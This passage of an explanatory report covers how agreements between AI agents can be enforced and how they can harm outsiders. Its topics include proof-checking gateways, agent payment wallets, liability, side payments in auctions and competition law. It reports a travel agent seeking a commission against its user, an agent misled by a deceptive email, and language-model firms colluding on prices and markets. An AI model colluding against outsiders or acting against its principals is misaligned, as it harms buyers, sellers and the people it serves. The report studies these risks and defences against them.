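Agents may worry that a mediator won't follow the plan it announced. Running the mediator in a trusted execution environment could reassure them. This is a protected part of a processor that isolates a program and its data from the machine's other software. Outsiders can verify which program is running there through a procedure called remote attestation, so agents could check a mediator's code before they delegate to it.

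*zk-agreements* (Liu and Green, 2025) uses such hardware to settle confidential contracts. The buyer and seller sign an agreement and lock its value in a smart contract. An evaluator later collects data about what happened, and a program inside the hardware calculates how far the parties complied. The smart contract then splits the money in that proportion, so with 1,000 in escrow and a compliance ratio of 0.8, the seller gets 800 and the buyer 200. A zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing anything else, links the result to the signed agreement while keeping its terms private.

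Liu and Green illustrate the design with a tenant's security deposit. The hardware can apply the agreed rule to a report of damage, but it can't inspect the flat, so the parties still depend on the evaluator to do that.

The design also assumes that nobody physically tampers with the hardware, and it relies on the manufacturer's protections against leaks through side channels such as timing. The assumption about tampering is weak for a mediator, because the operator may own the machine and have physical access to it. The agents also have to understand the program they have verified, and the mediator still needs a way to control their actions, for instance by holding the only keys to their accounts.

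### Checking each action before it runs

A newer proposal, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), tries to prevent breaches altogether. The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, its only route to the tools the contract covers. With each request, such as a payment or a booking, the agent must supply a formal proof that the action respects the contract. The Airlock runs the action only if the proof is correct.

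The proof has to establish that

for every state *s*′ that the action could produce, *s*′ satisfies the contract.

The agent usually sees only part of the current situation, so its proof must cover every situation consistent with what it sees. The proof must also allow for changes that occur while the agent prepares its request. The agent, which nobody trusts, has to find the proof itself. This can be hard, but checking the proof is easy.

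Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with a family that hires a travel agency's agent. The contract caps spending at 2,000 euros, requires hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and allows the passport to be sent only to the consulate. A language model that both sides chose in advance supplies the ratings. The agency's agent first tries to book a partner hotel that would pay it a commission. That hotel has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock blocks the booking. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, and asking again returns the same recorded answer. Later, a deceptive email leads it to try to send the passport to a stranger, which also fails. Once it has made the bookings and the visa has come through, it proves that the job is complete and collects 300 euros from escrow without needing the family's approval.

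Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the agreed constraints hold throughout, even if the agent is malicious, and they have checked the mathematics by computer. The guarantee depends on the Airlock's software working correctly and on accurate descriptions of what each tool can do. If a payment service charges a fee that its description rules out, an agent could exceed the budget even with a valid proof. The framework makes a party responsible for each such assumption, which makes the remaining trust explicit but doesn't remove it.

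In the running example, a contract of this kind could block defection instead of fining it, but only if the agents can't defect outside the Airlock. The present version covers only one agent under one contract, so binding both players would take further work. It can also wrongly stop an honest agent from acting if the agent can't find a proof in time, which is the equivalent of a wrongful fine. Nobody yet knows how often this would happen, because Ciliberto and colleagues leave the practical evaluation to later work.

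Simpler checks already exist as software. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) runs eight fixed tests on every payment, including a spending limit, a list of permitted recipients and a total budget, and sends any payment that fails to a person for approval. It also lets two agents sign a joint commitment for an outside escrow to verify. The code is public, but Wang has specified and not yet run the experiment to measure how many unauthorised payments it stops. Wang states that the guarantee does not hold if the agent can access the signing functions directly. The Airlock has a similar condition, so both designs depend on somebody configuring the agent's surroundings correctly.

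### What payment systems enforced in late 2026

The payment systems that companies have launched are much less ambitious. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (November 13, 2026) announced a wallet that lets agents pay for things, at first only for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US. Every purchase requires a security check. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, the user reviews the items and the total, then confirms with a fingerprint or face scan. The system records what the user approved, and the agent never sees the card details.

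OpenAI expects users to eventually approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, category or time. Visa is preparing for this too. In June, Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported plans for users to set spending caps and restrict merchants, and for Visa to handle fraud detection, refunds and chargebacks (returns of disputed payments to customers).

These systems control what an agent may spend, and card rules offer some protection if goods are faulty or don't arrive. Neither enforces an agreement between two agents about how each will behave. A chargeback comes closest because it takes money back after a breach, but it covers only purchases, not promises such as leaving some apples in the orchard.

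Even for purchases, a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the customer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes a new open standard that partly fills this gap by recording the terms an agent accepted before a purchase and halting riskier choices until a person approves them.

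Disputes are also harder to judge when no person made the purchase. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce* reports a warning that fraud systems rely on human habits, such as typical purchase patterns, that agents don't show. They may then mistake honest purchases for fraud, which amounts to a higher *q*. Chargebacks911 sells software for managing disputes, so it has an interest in the warning, but the problem is plausible. American Express has committed to covering erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network.

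A platform can enforce more than this by freezing accounts or excluding agents that cheat, but users then have to trust the platform. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, points out that OpenAI takes no cut of wallet transactions at launch, but that a platform earning money from merchants would have a conflict of interest its users couldn't see. Courts are more independent, but they are slow and expensive. A lawsuit is impractical for an agent that pays a tenth of a cent for a single answer from another model, as in one of Xu's examples.

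### Perfect enforcement of the wrong terms

A reliable enforcer can make a badly written agreement worse. Suppose that cooperating in the running example normally lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, but that on one day in ten it lowers the agent's own payoff by 12, which the contract doesn't mention. If an enforcer makes defection impossible, each agent gains 1 on each of the nine normal days and loses 10 on the other, compared with mutual defection. Over ten days, each ends up 1 worse off than with no contract. If a defector instead paid the other agent a fine of 2, both would defect only on the tenth day, and each would end up 9 better off than with no contract.

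Real contracts nearly always have gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) reviews the reasons economists and lawyers have given. The parties can't foresee everything, and writing down everything they can foresee would cost too much. Some events can't be verified by a court. Sometimes the parties leave a term open on purpose, because they expect to know more later and would rather renegotiate or let a judge decide. Even a simple order for 100 pounds of peas at $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

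"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" is mainly about the reward functions that designers give to AI systems, which it treats as incomplete contracts. In one example, a designer rewards a robot for carrying boxes across a room. A vase later appears in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't mention vases. A person whose contract had the same wording would walk around the vase, because courts and customs add implied terms to the written ones, and the person knows that breaking it would bring a bill or at least a bad reputation.

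Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that this outside support makes it reasonable for people to sign incomplete contracts, because each party can expect a neutral process to fill the gaps sensibly. A smart contract has no such process, since it applies its code to whatever happens. This rigidity prevents a party from talking its way out of an obligation, but it also prevents anyone from making an exception for an event such as a hurricane.

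Adding more measurable terms to a contract can backfire. If a garage pays its mechanics for each completed repair, they have a reason to recommend repairs that the customer doesn't need. When other duties, such as honest diagnosis, are hard to measure, it can be better to weaken the reward or leave it out than to enforce it strictly. The same would hold for software agents paid by the task.

Some newer designs are meant to find gaps in an agreement early or leave room for judgement. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest a separate AI system that drafts formal clauses, explains them in ordinary language and searches for outcomes that satisfy the clauses but make no sense, such as a flight and a hotel booked for different dates. The Legal Context Protocol refers risky choices to a person. Wagman would let users set the conditions for such referrals, for example by requiring the agent to ask before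 it buys anything nonrefundable. These methods take up some of the time that delegation was supposed to save, and they help only when somebody recognises the gap.

### Who answers for an agent

A fine deters a breach only if it leaves the agent that chooses the action, or whoever controls that agent, worse off. Ciliberto and colleagues note that the law doesn't generally treat an AI agent as a legal person liable for a breach, although the people or companies behind it may be liable. Whether a fine deters therefore depends in practice on which of them pays it.

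Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* sets out how US law answers this for payments that a user didn't intend:

- For electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account, the law presumes that the consumer authorised the payment if they gave the agent their credentials, even if the agent exceeded its instructions.
- For credit cards, apparent authority is enough to make a payment authorised. A consumer can still dispute goods that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed, and the merchant usually bears the loss.
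- For commercial payment orders and all wire transfers, the customer is generally bound if the bank followed an agreed security procedure in good faith.

The position between users and banks is thus fairly clear, but the law doesn't settle who pays when a user blames the company that provided the agent. Visa requires such providers to register, verify the user's instructions and keep records. Complying may protect a provider from Visa's penalties, but the user can still bring a claim against it.

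In Wagman's example, an agent with a $5,000 budget for a family holiday books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It stayed within the budget and every merchant delivered what it ordered, so the usual grounds for a dispute don't fit well. The user may have given vague instructions, the model may have misread clear ones, or a merchant's agent may have talked it into worse terms. Wagman proposes deciding in advance who bears the loss, perhaps by assigning it to whichever party could have prevented the harm most cheaply. The card industry did something similar when it moved certain counterfeit-fraud losses onto businesses that hadn't adopted chip technology.

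Liability requires tracing an agent to its owner, which is difficult with software. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, observe that people can copy, branch and fine-tune agents, so an agent may have no single future self. If it places no value on what happens to its copies and later versions, the risk of a bad reputation gives it little reason to cooperate now. In their experiments with frontier models, the framing of the task could change behaviour dramatically, so relying on a model's concern for its own future would be unwise.

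Several projects aim to give agents lasting identities. In *TessIndex*, Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026) propose a registry that links each agent to its owner, creator and record of past work, and uses a blockchain to reveal tampering. They review several existing registries and conclude that each covers only part of the problem, such as naming or reputation. A registry also helps only if others refuse to deal with unregistered agents.

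Xu would go further and let agents without money use their reputation as collateral, so that a default damages their score. Xu also wants anyone to be able to create a new identity without permission, and these aims conflict. If an agent gains 1 by cheating, its owner still profits if replacing it with an equally reputable agent costs less than 1. Reputation is therefore worth as much as it costs to rebuild, which may be very little for a new agent and a lot for one with years of good trades.

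A deposit from the owner deters cheating more reliably than deleting the agent that cheated, provided the deposit covers all the copies that could cheat at once. After a deletion, the owner can keep the proceeds and start another copy. If 100 copies could each gain 1 by cheating and the enforcer catches every breach, a shared deposit of 1.5 deters a single copy but not all of them together. Deterring all 100 would take a deposit of at least 100.

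## Agreements that harm outsiders

So far, welfare has meant the total reward of the agents in the game. An agreement can raise that total but do more harm than good overall if it hurts somebody outside the game. Suppose that in the running example, each act of cooperation also reduces a bystander's payoff by 1.5. A contract that makes both agents cooperate then raises their joint payoff from −4 to −2 but reduces the bystander's by 3. Both agents are willing to sign it, even though total welfare including the bystander's falls by 1.

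In the story that gave the prisoner's dilemma its name, two suspects cooperate by staying silent, while the public would prefer them to confess. Competing sellers can also cooperate by keeping prices high, at buyers' expense. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls such unwanted cooperation between AI systems collusion.

### Users who let their agents pay

Kolumbus and colleagues study people who send learning agents to play for them and can let those agents pay one another. Their model has two phases:

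1. Each user chooses a payment policy, which sets what their agent pays each other agent after every possible combination of actions, up to a large cap.
2. The agents play the same game over and over. All are no-regret learners that count payments as part of their reward.

The users care about their long-run average reward after payments. Their policies resemble the promises in Jackson and Wilkie's model, but here the agents learn from their rewards instead of reasoning about the promises. The main example is a lopsided prisoner's dilemma.

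| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 2/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 |
| Agent 1 defects | 2, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

Without payments, both agents learn to defect and get 1/3 each. If user 1's policy pays 0.35 to agent 2 whenever agent 2 cooperates, defecting is still dominant for agent 1. Against a defector, agent 2 now gets 0.35 by cooperating and 1/3 by defecting, so it learns to cooperate. User 1 ends up with 1.65 and user 2 with 0.35, so both do better than without payments.

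User 1 would gain nothing by paying for mutual cooperation. Agent 2 gets 1 by defecting on a cooperator and 2/3 by cooperating, so the payment would have to be at least 1/3, which would leave user 1 with the 1/3 it already had. To make the profitable outcome an equilibrium between the users, user 1 also commits agent 1 to paying the maximum whenever agent 1 cooperates, so that user 2 can't profitably pay agent 1 to cooperate. In a second equilibrium the roles are reversed, and total welfare is 1, which is more than the 2/3 from mutual defection but less than the 4/3 from mutual cooperation.

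### Why users seldom leave payments at zero

Kolumbus and colleagues call a game stable if, whichever no-regret agents the users have, no user gains by introducing payments when nobody else uses them. Many games fail this test. A user can profit from paying the others to move to a new outcome exactly when

(rise in total welfare) > (sum, over the other agents, of each one's best possible reward against the new outcome minus its current reward).

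In the example, moving from mutual defection to the outcome where only agent 2 cooperates raises welfare by 4/3. Agent 2 already gets 1/3, its best reward against a defector, so the right-hand side of the condition is zero. For mutual cooperation, both sides equal 2/3 and the condition fails.

If the new outcome is a Nash equilibrium, the average cost of reaching it shrinks to zero, as it does when an outside principal steers no-regret learners. A game is therefore unstable if no-regret learners could settle on an outcome with lower welfare than the game's best pure-strategy equilibrium.

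With two users, every equilibrium of the payment game leaves both at least as well off as without payments. A user who was worse off could promise to refund everything the other agent paid and make no other payments, which would restore the original game. This argument assumes that users can predict each other's policies, so it doesn't cover users who randomise over policies. It also fails with three or more users, because one user may be unable to profitably cancel payments between two others.

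### Bidders who pay each other

In an auction, the seller is affected by the bidders' payments but has no agent in the game. Suppose two agents bid repeatedly in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The item is worth 10 to bidder 1 and 8 to bidder 2, and ties go to bidder 1. If both bid what the item is worth to them, bidder 1 wins, pays 8 and gains 2.

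User 1 can do much better with two promises. The first is that agent 1 pays agent 2 0.1 if agent 1 bids 10 and agent 2 bids 0. The second is that agent 1 pays agent 2 the maximum the model allows, say 50, if agent 1 bids anything other than 10. Agent 1 therefore learns always to bid 10. To win, agent 2 would have to pay 10 for something worth 8 to it, so it learns to bid 0 and collect the 0.1. User 2 could offer to refund the 50 but can't offer more, so agent 1 still has no reason to lose an auction it can win for almost nothing.

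Kolumbus and colleagues prove that such policies are an approximate equilibrium for any number of bidders, provided the two highest values differ. The bidders take the whole value, and the seller earns nothing once the agents have learned.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. Without side payments, many standard learners settle on a price of about 8. Among simple payment policies, user 1's best is to pay agent 2 half of bidder 2's value, here 4, whenever agent 2 bids 0. Agent 2 then never bids more than 4, because winning at a higher price would leave it with less than the 4 it can get by bidding 0, so agent 1 doesn't need to bid more than 4 either. Both vary their bids between 0 and 4, and agent 2 wins about 29% of the time.

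| | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either auction, price of 8 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Second-price with payments | 9.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 10 |
| First-price with payments | 3.6 | 4 | 1.8 | 9.4 |

The last row describes one policy, and the guarantee that covers every equilibrium is weaker. User 1 can always refund what it receives and switch to this policy, so it gets at least 3.6 in every equilibrium. User 2 also gets a positive amount, so the seller gets less than 6.4. This result holds for two bidders whose agents nearly always choose whatever has earned the most so far. In simulations of 100,000 auctions, the agents' bids closely matched the predictions.

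A third bidder who stays out of the deal gives the seller some protection in a first-price auction. If that bidder values the item at 5, either of the other two must bid at least 5 to win. User 1's best payment falls to 1.5, and the winning price stays between 5 and 6.5. The seller has no such protection in a second-price auction, because user 1 can pay every rival a little to bid 0.

In the second-price example, the bidders gain what the seller loses, so their combined payoff doesn't change. But if the item cost the seller 3 to supply, the seller would stop selling, and the 7 of value that each sale creates would be lost.

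### Contracts and mediators between competitors

In the first-price auction, contracts and mediators can hurt the seller even more than side payments do. If the two bidders sign a contract that fines bidder 2 for bidding more than 0, bidder 1 wins without paying the seller and can compensate bidder 2 with a small signing payment. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that a single proposer will find the contract that maximises the parties' total reward. When the parties are the two bidders, that contract gives them a total of 10 and the seller nothing.

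A mediator can achieve nearly the same result without side payments. In nine auctions out of ten, it could bid 0 for both bidders and let bidder 1 win. In the tenth, it could enter a tiny bid for bidder 2, who would win. Bidder 1's expected payoff is then 9 and bidder 2's is 0.8. Both delegate, because if either refuses, the mediator bids 8 for the other, which leaves a refusing bidder 1 with about 2 and a refusing bidder 2 with nothing.

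The benchmarks for these devices count only the players' rewards, so they don't measure harm to outsiders. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents that disregard everyone else can be collusion, and they advise using their results with caution.

The concern is realistic because language models already coordinate without these devices. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) cites experiments in which the models kept prices above the competitive level, divided up markets and coordinated in auctions. Cartels have been fragile because each member gains by undercutting the others. A smart contract could remove that weakness. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of the field, describes a proposal in which the contract automatically records any sale below the agreed price and punishes the seller.

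### Giving outsiders a seat

One answer is to require the consent of everyone affected. If the seller had to sign the bidders' contract, it would refuse anything that paid it less than 8. The total can't exceed 10, so the bidders couldn't get more than the 2 they already had between them. The same veto would protect the bystander in the first example, who loses 3 while the agents gain only 2. When an agreement lowers total welfare, the winners can't fully compensate the losers and still gain, so no version of it would get everyone's consent.

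This works for one seller but is much harder for thousands of customers, who may not know that an agreement exists. In practice, somebody would have to represent them.

Blockchain fee auctions show why an outsider needs a veto over deals that exclude it. Users bid to have their transactions included in the next block, and the miner who assembles the block collects fees. Such an auction passes a common test if no group of users and miners could gain together through payments made outside the auction. According to *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023), Ethereum's fee rule passes this test when blocks are large.

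Landis and Schwartzbach show that users can gain at the miner's expense. One user posts a smart contract that gets their own transaction included for almost nothing and makes the other users enter a lottery for the remaining space. Fees collapse, so all the users benefit and the miner loses. The attack works if the highest-value transactions aren't worth much more than the middling ones.

### Enforcers that refuse or punish

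An enforcer could decline to carry out harmful agreements. For example, an escrow service might reject any contract that pays a bidder for bidding low. But an enforcer often can't tell from a contract's terms whom it hurts. The fine of 1.5 for defecting looks the same whether or not there is a bystander. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists distinguishing harmful collusion from useful cooperation as an open problem.

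Punishing harmful results may be easier than screening contracts. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested this on pairs of language-model firms that repeatedly chose how much of several goods to produce. Firms in such markets can collude by each specialising in different goods. The researchers compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each:

- With no rules, severe collusion occurred in half of the runs.
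- A written ban on collusion in the models' prompts brought no reliable improvement.
- With a public list of violations and penalties, and a program that checked market results and applied the penalties, severe collusion fell to 5.6%.

The program didn't alter the firms' decisions, so the improvement came from the rules and their penalties. This is good evidence that enforcement works better than instructions. But both the program and the researchers identified collusion from market results, so firms that learned to collude in less visible ways might have gone undetected.

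Another approach is to make colluders distrust each other. In *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017), a client gives the same computation to two cloud companies and compares their answers. The companies could save effort by agreeing on the same made-up answer, and could each put down a deposit to enforce that agreement. The client therefore takes deposits from both companies and offers a second contract that protects whichever one reports the plot. The informer can still submit the made-up answer, so it also keeps its deposit under the collusive agreement. Each company then has a reason to betray the other, which makes the agreement worthless. The researchers built these contracts on Ethereum. The method requires a client that can establish the right answer after a report.

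### Disclosure and audits

A seller who knows that bidders may be paying each other can set a minimum price. With a minimum of 7, bidder 1 still wins but gains at most 3, whatever the bidders pay each other. But the seller has to know roughly what the item is worth, because it won't sell if the minimum is above 10.

Publishing every agreement could also help colluders. *Algorithmic collusion* notes that smart contracts can let firms see which strategies their rivals have committed to, which makes those rivals easier to trust. Disclosing agreements confidentially to a regulator or an auditor avoids this problem.

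If agents have no written agreement to disclose, an auditor has to test them. High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a cartel also needs a threat that makes undercutting unprofitable. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* proposes checking whether an agent punishes a rival that cuts its price. The tests include agents that can't collude and agents known to punish, so an auditor can check whether the method tells them apart.

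### Payments outside the platform

All of these remedies are weaker if agents can make deals elsewhere. An auction site may ban payments between bidders, but it can't detect a transfer on a blockchain or between accounts at another company. Kolumbus and colleagues point out that trading bots on blockchains already pay to have their transactions executed ahead of others. Some of the strategies this makes possible would be illegal in traditional markets.

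A ban on payments would make collusion harder for learning agents, although bidders can also repay one another without money, for instance by taking turns to win. Researchers have known for nearly a decade that first-price auctions have equilibria with low revenue, but Kolumbus and colleagues know of no earlier work showing how ordinary learning would reach them. Payments produced cooperation when even letting users misstate their goals to their own agents did not.

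A designer can instead look for rules that work even when participants sign contracts elsewhere. Landis and Schwartzbach compare two smart contracts for online purchases. Under one, a seller can post an outside contract that forces the buyer to reject goods that have already arrived and lose a deposit. The other withstands such attacks. A program can efficiently check whether outside contracts would change the equilibrium in two-player games where both players see every move, but this check is computationally intractable for games in general.

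### What competition law covers

Competition authorities can act across platforms, but in the US their main tool, section 1 of the Sherman Act, requires an agreement. It plainly applies when people arrange to pay a rival to bid low. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that in August a jury convicted an Oklahoma company and two of its staff of rigging bids for road-building work. They and their competitors had divided contracts by region, then deliberately bid high or didn't bid. An agent that takes money to bid 0 in an ordinary auction does much the same.

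The law is less settled when competitors hand their decisions to the same program, as they would with a mediator. In July 2026, a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit by hotel guests against casino-hotels in Atlantic City and their software provider, in an opinion by McKee (2026). According to Morrison Foerster, the guests allege that the hotels gave the software current, non-public prices and occupancy figures, knew that their rivals did the same, and nearly always followed its recommendations. The ruling only lets the case proceed. Covington's *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Lawsuit* (2026) notes that the only other appeals court to consider such a claim had upheld its dismissal.

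Holland & Knight (2026) see a consensus emerging that such claims can proceed if the competitors pooled sensitive data, but not if they merely used the same software. A mediator that acts on several bidders' private values would fall into the first, riskier category. In Goodwin's *Regulators Consider A New Theory On Algorithmic Coordination*, the lawyer Arman Oruc objects that firms may choose the same tool simply because it is good.

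US prosecutors have said that they may bring criminal charges over shared pricing tools, but A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools* notes that no court has yet tested this. Under European law, firms can be liable even if they never negotiated with each other. Mondaq's *Europe Steps Up Antitrust Enforcement Against Algorithmic Pricing* describes a 2016 ruling on travel agencies whose shared booking platform automatically capped discounts. The EU's highest court held that agencies could be liable if they knew about the cap and accepted it. By the same logic, firms that consent to a mediator that keeps prices high could also be liable.

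The largest gap in competition law concerns agents that learn on their own that coordination is profitable. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing And AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance* explains that the law has historically required some form of agreement or concerted practice, which may be missing in such cases. The second-price auction is close to such a case, because only user 1 adopts a payment policy, while user 2 does nothing and may not know why its agent has started to bid 0. It is unclear whether a court would call that an agreement.

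Evidence of collusion may be easier to find when agents pay each other than when they only match prices. Mondaq also describes a UK case against two poster sellers on Amazon that had programmed their software not to undercut each other. When the software malfunctioned, employees complained to each other by email, which left a record of the scheme. Software agents may never write such emails, but regular payments to a rival that always bids 0 would also leave a record.
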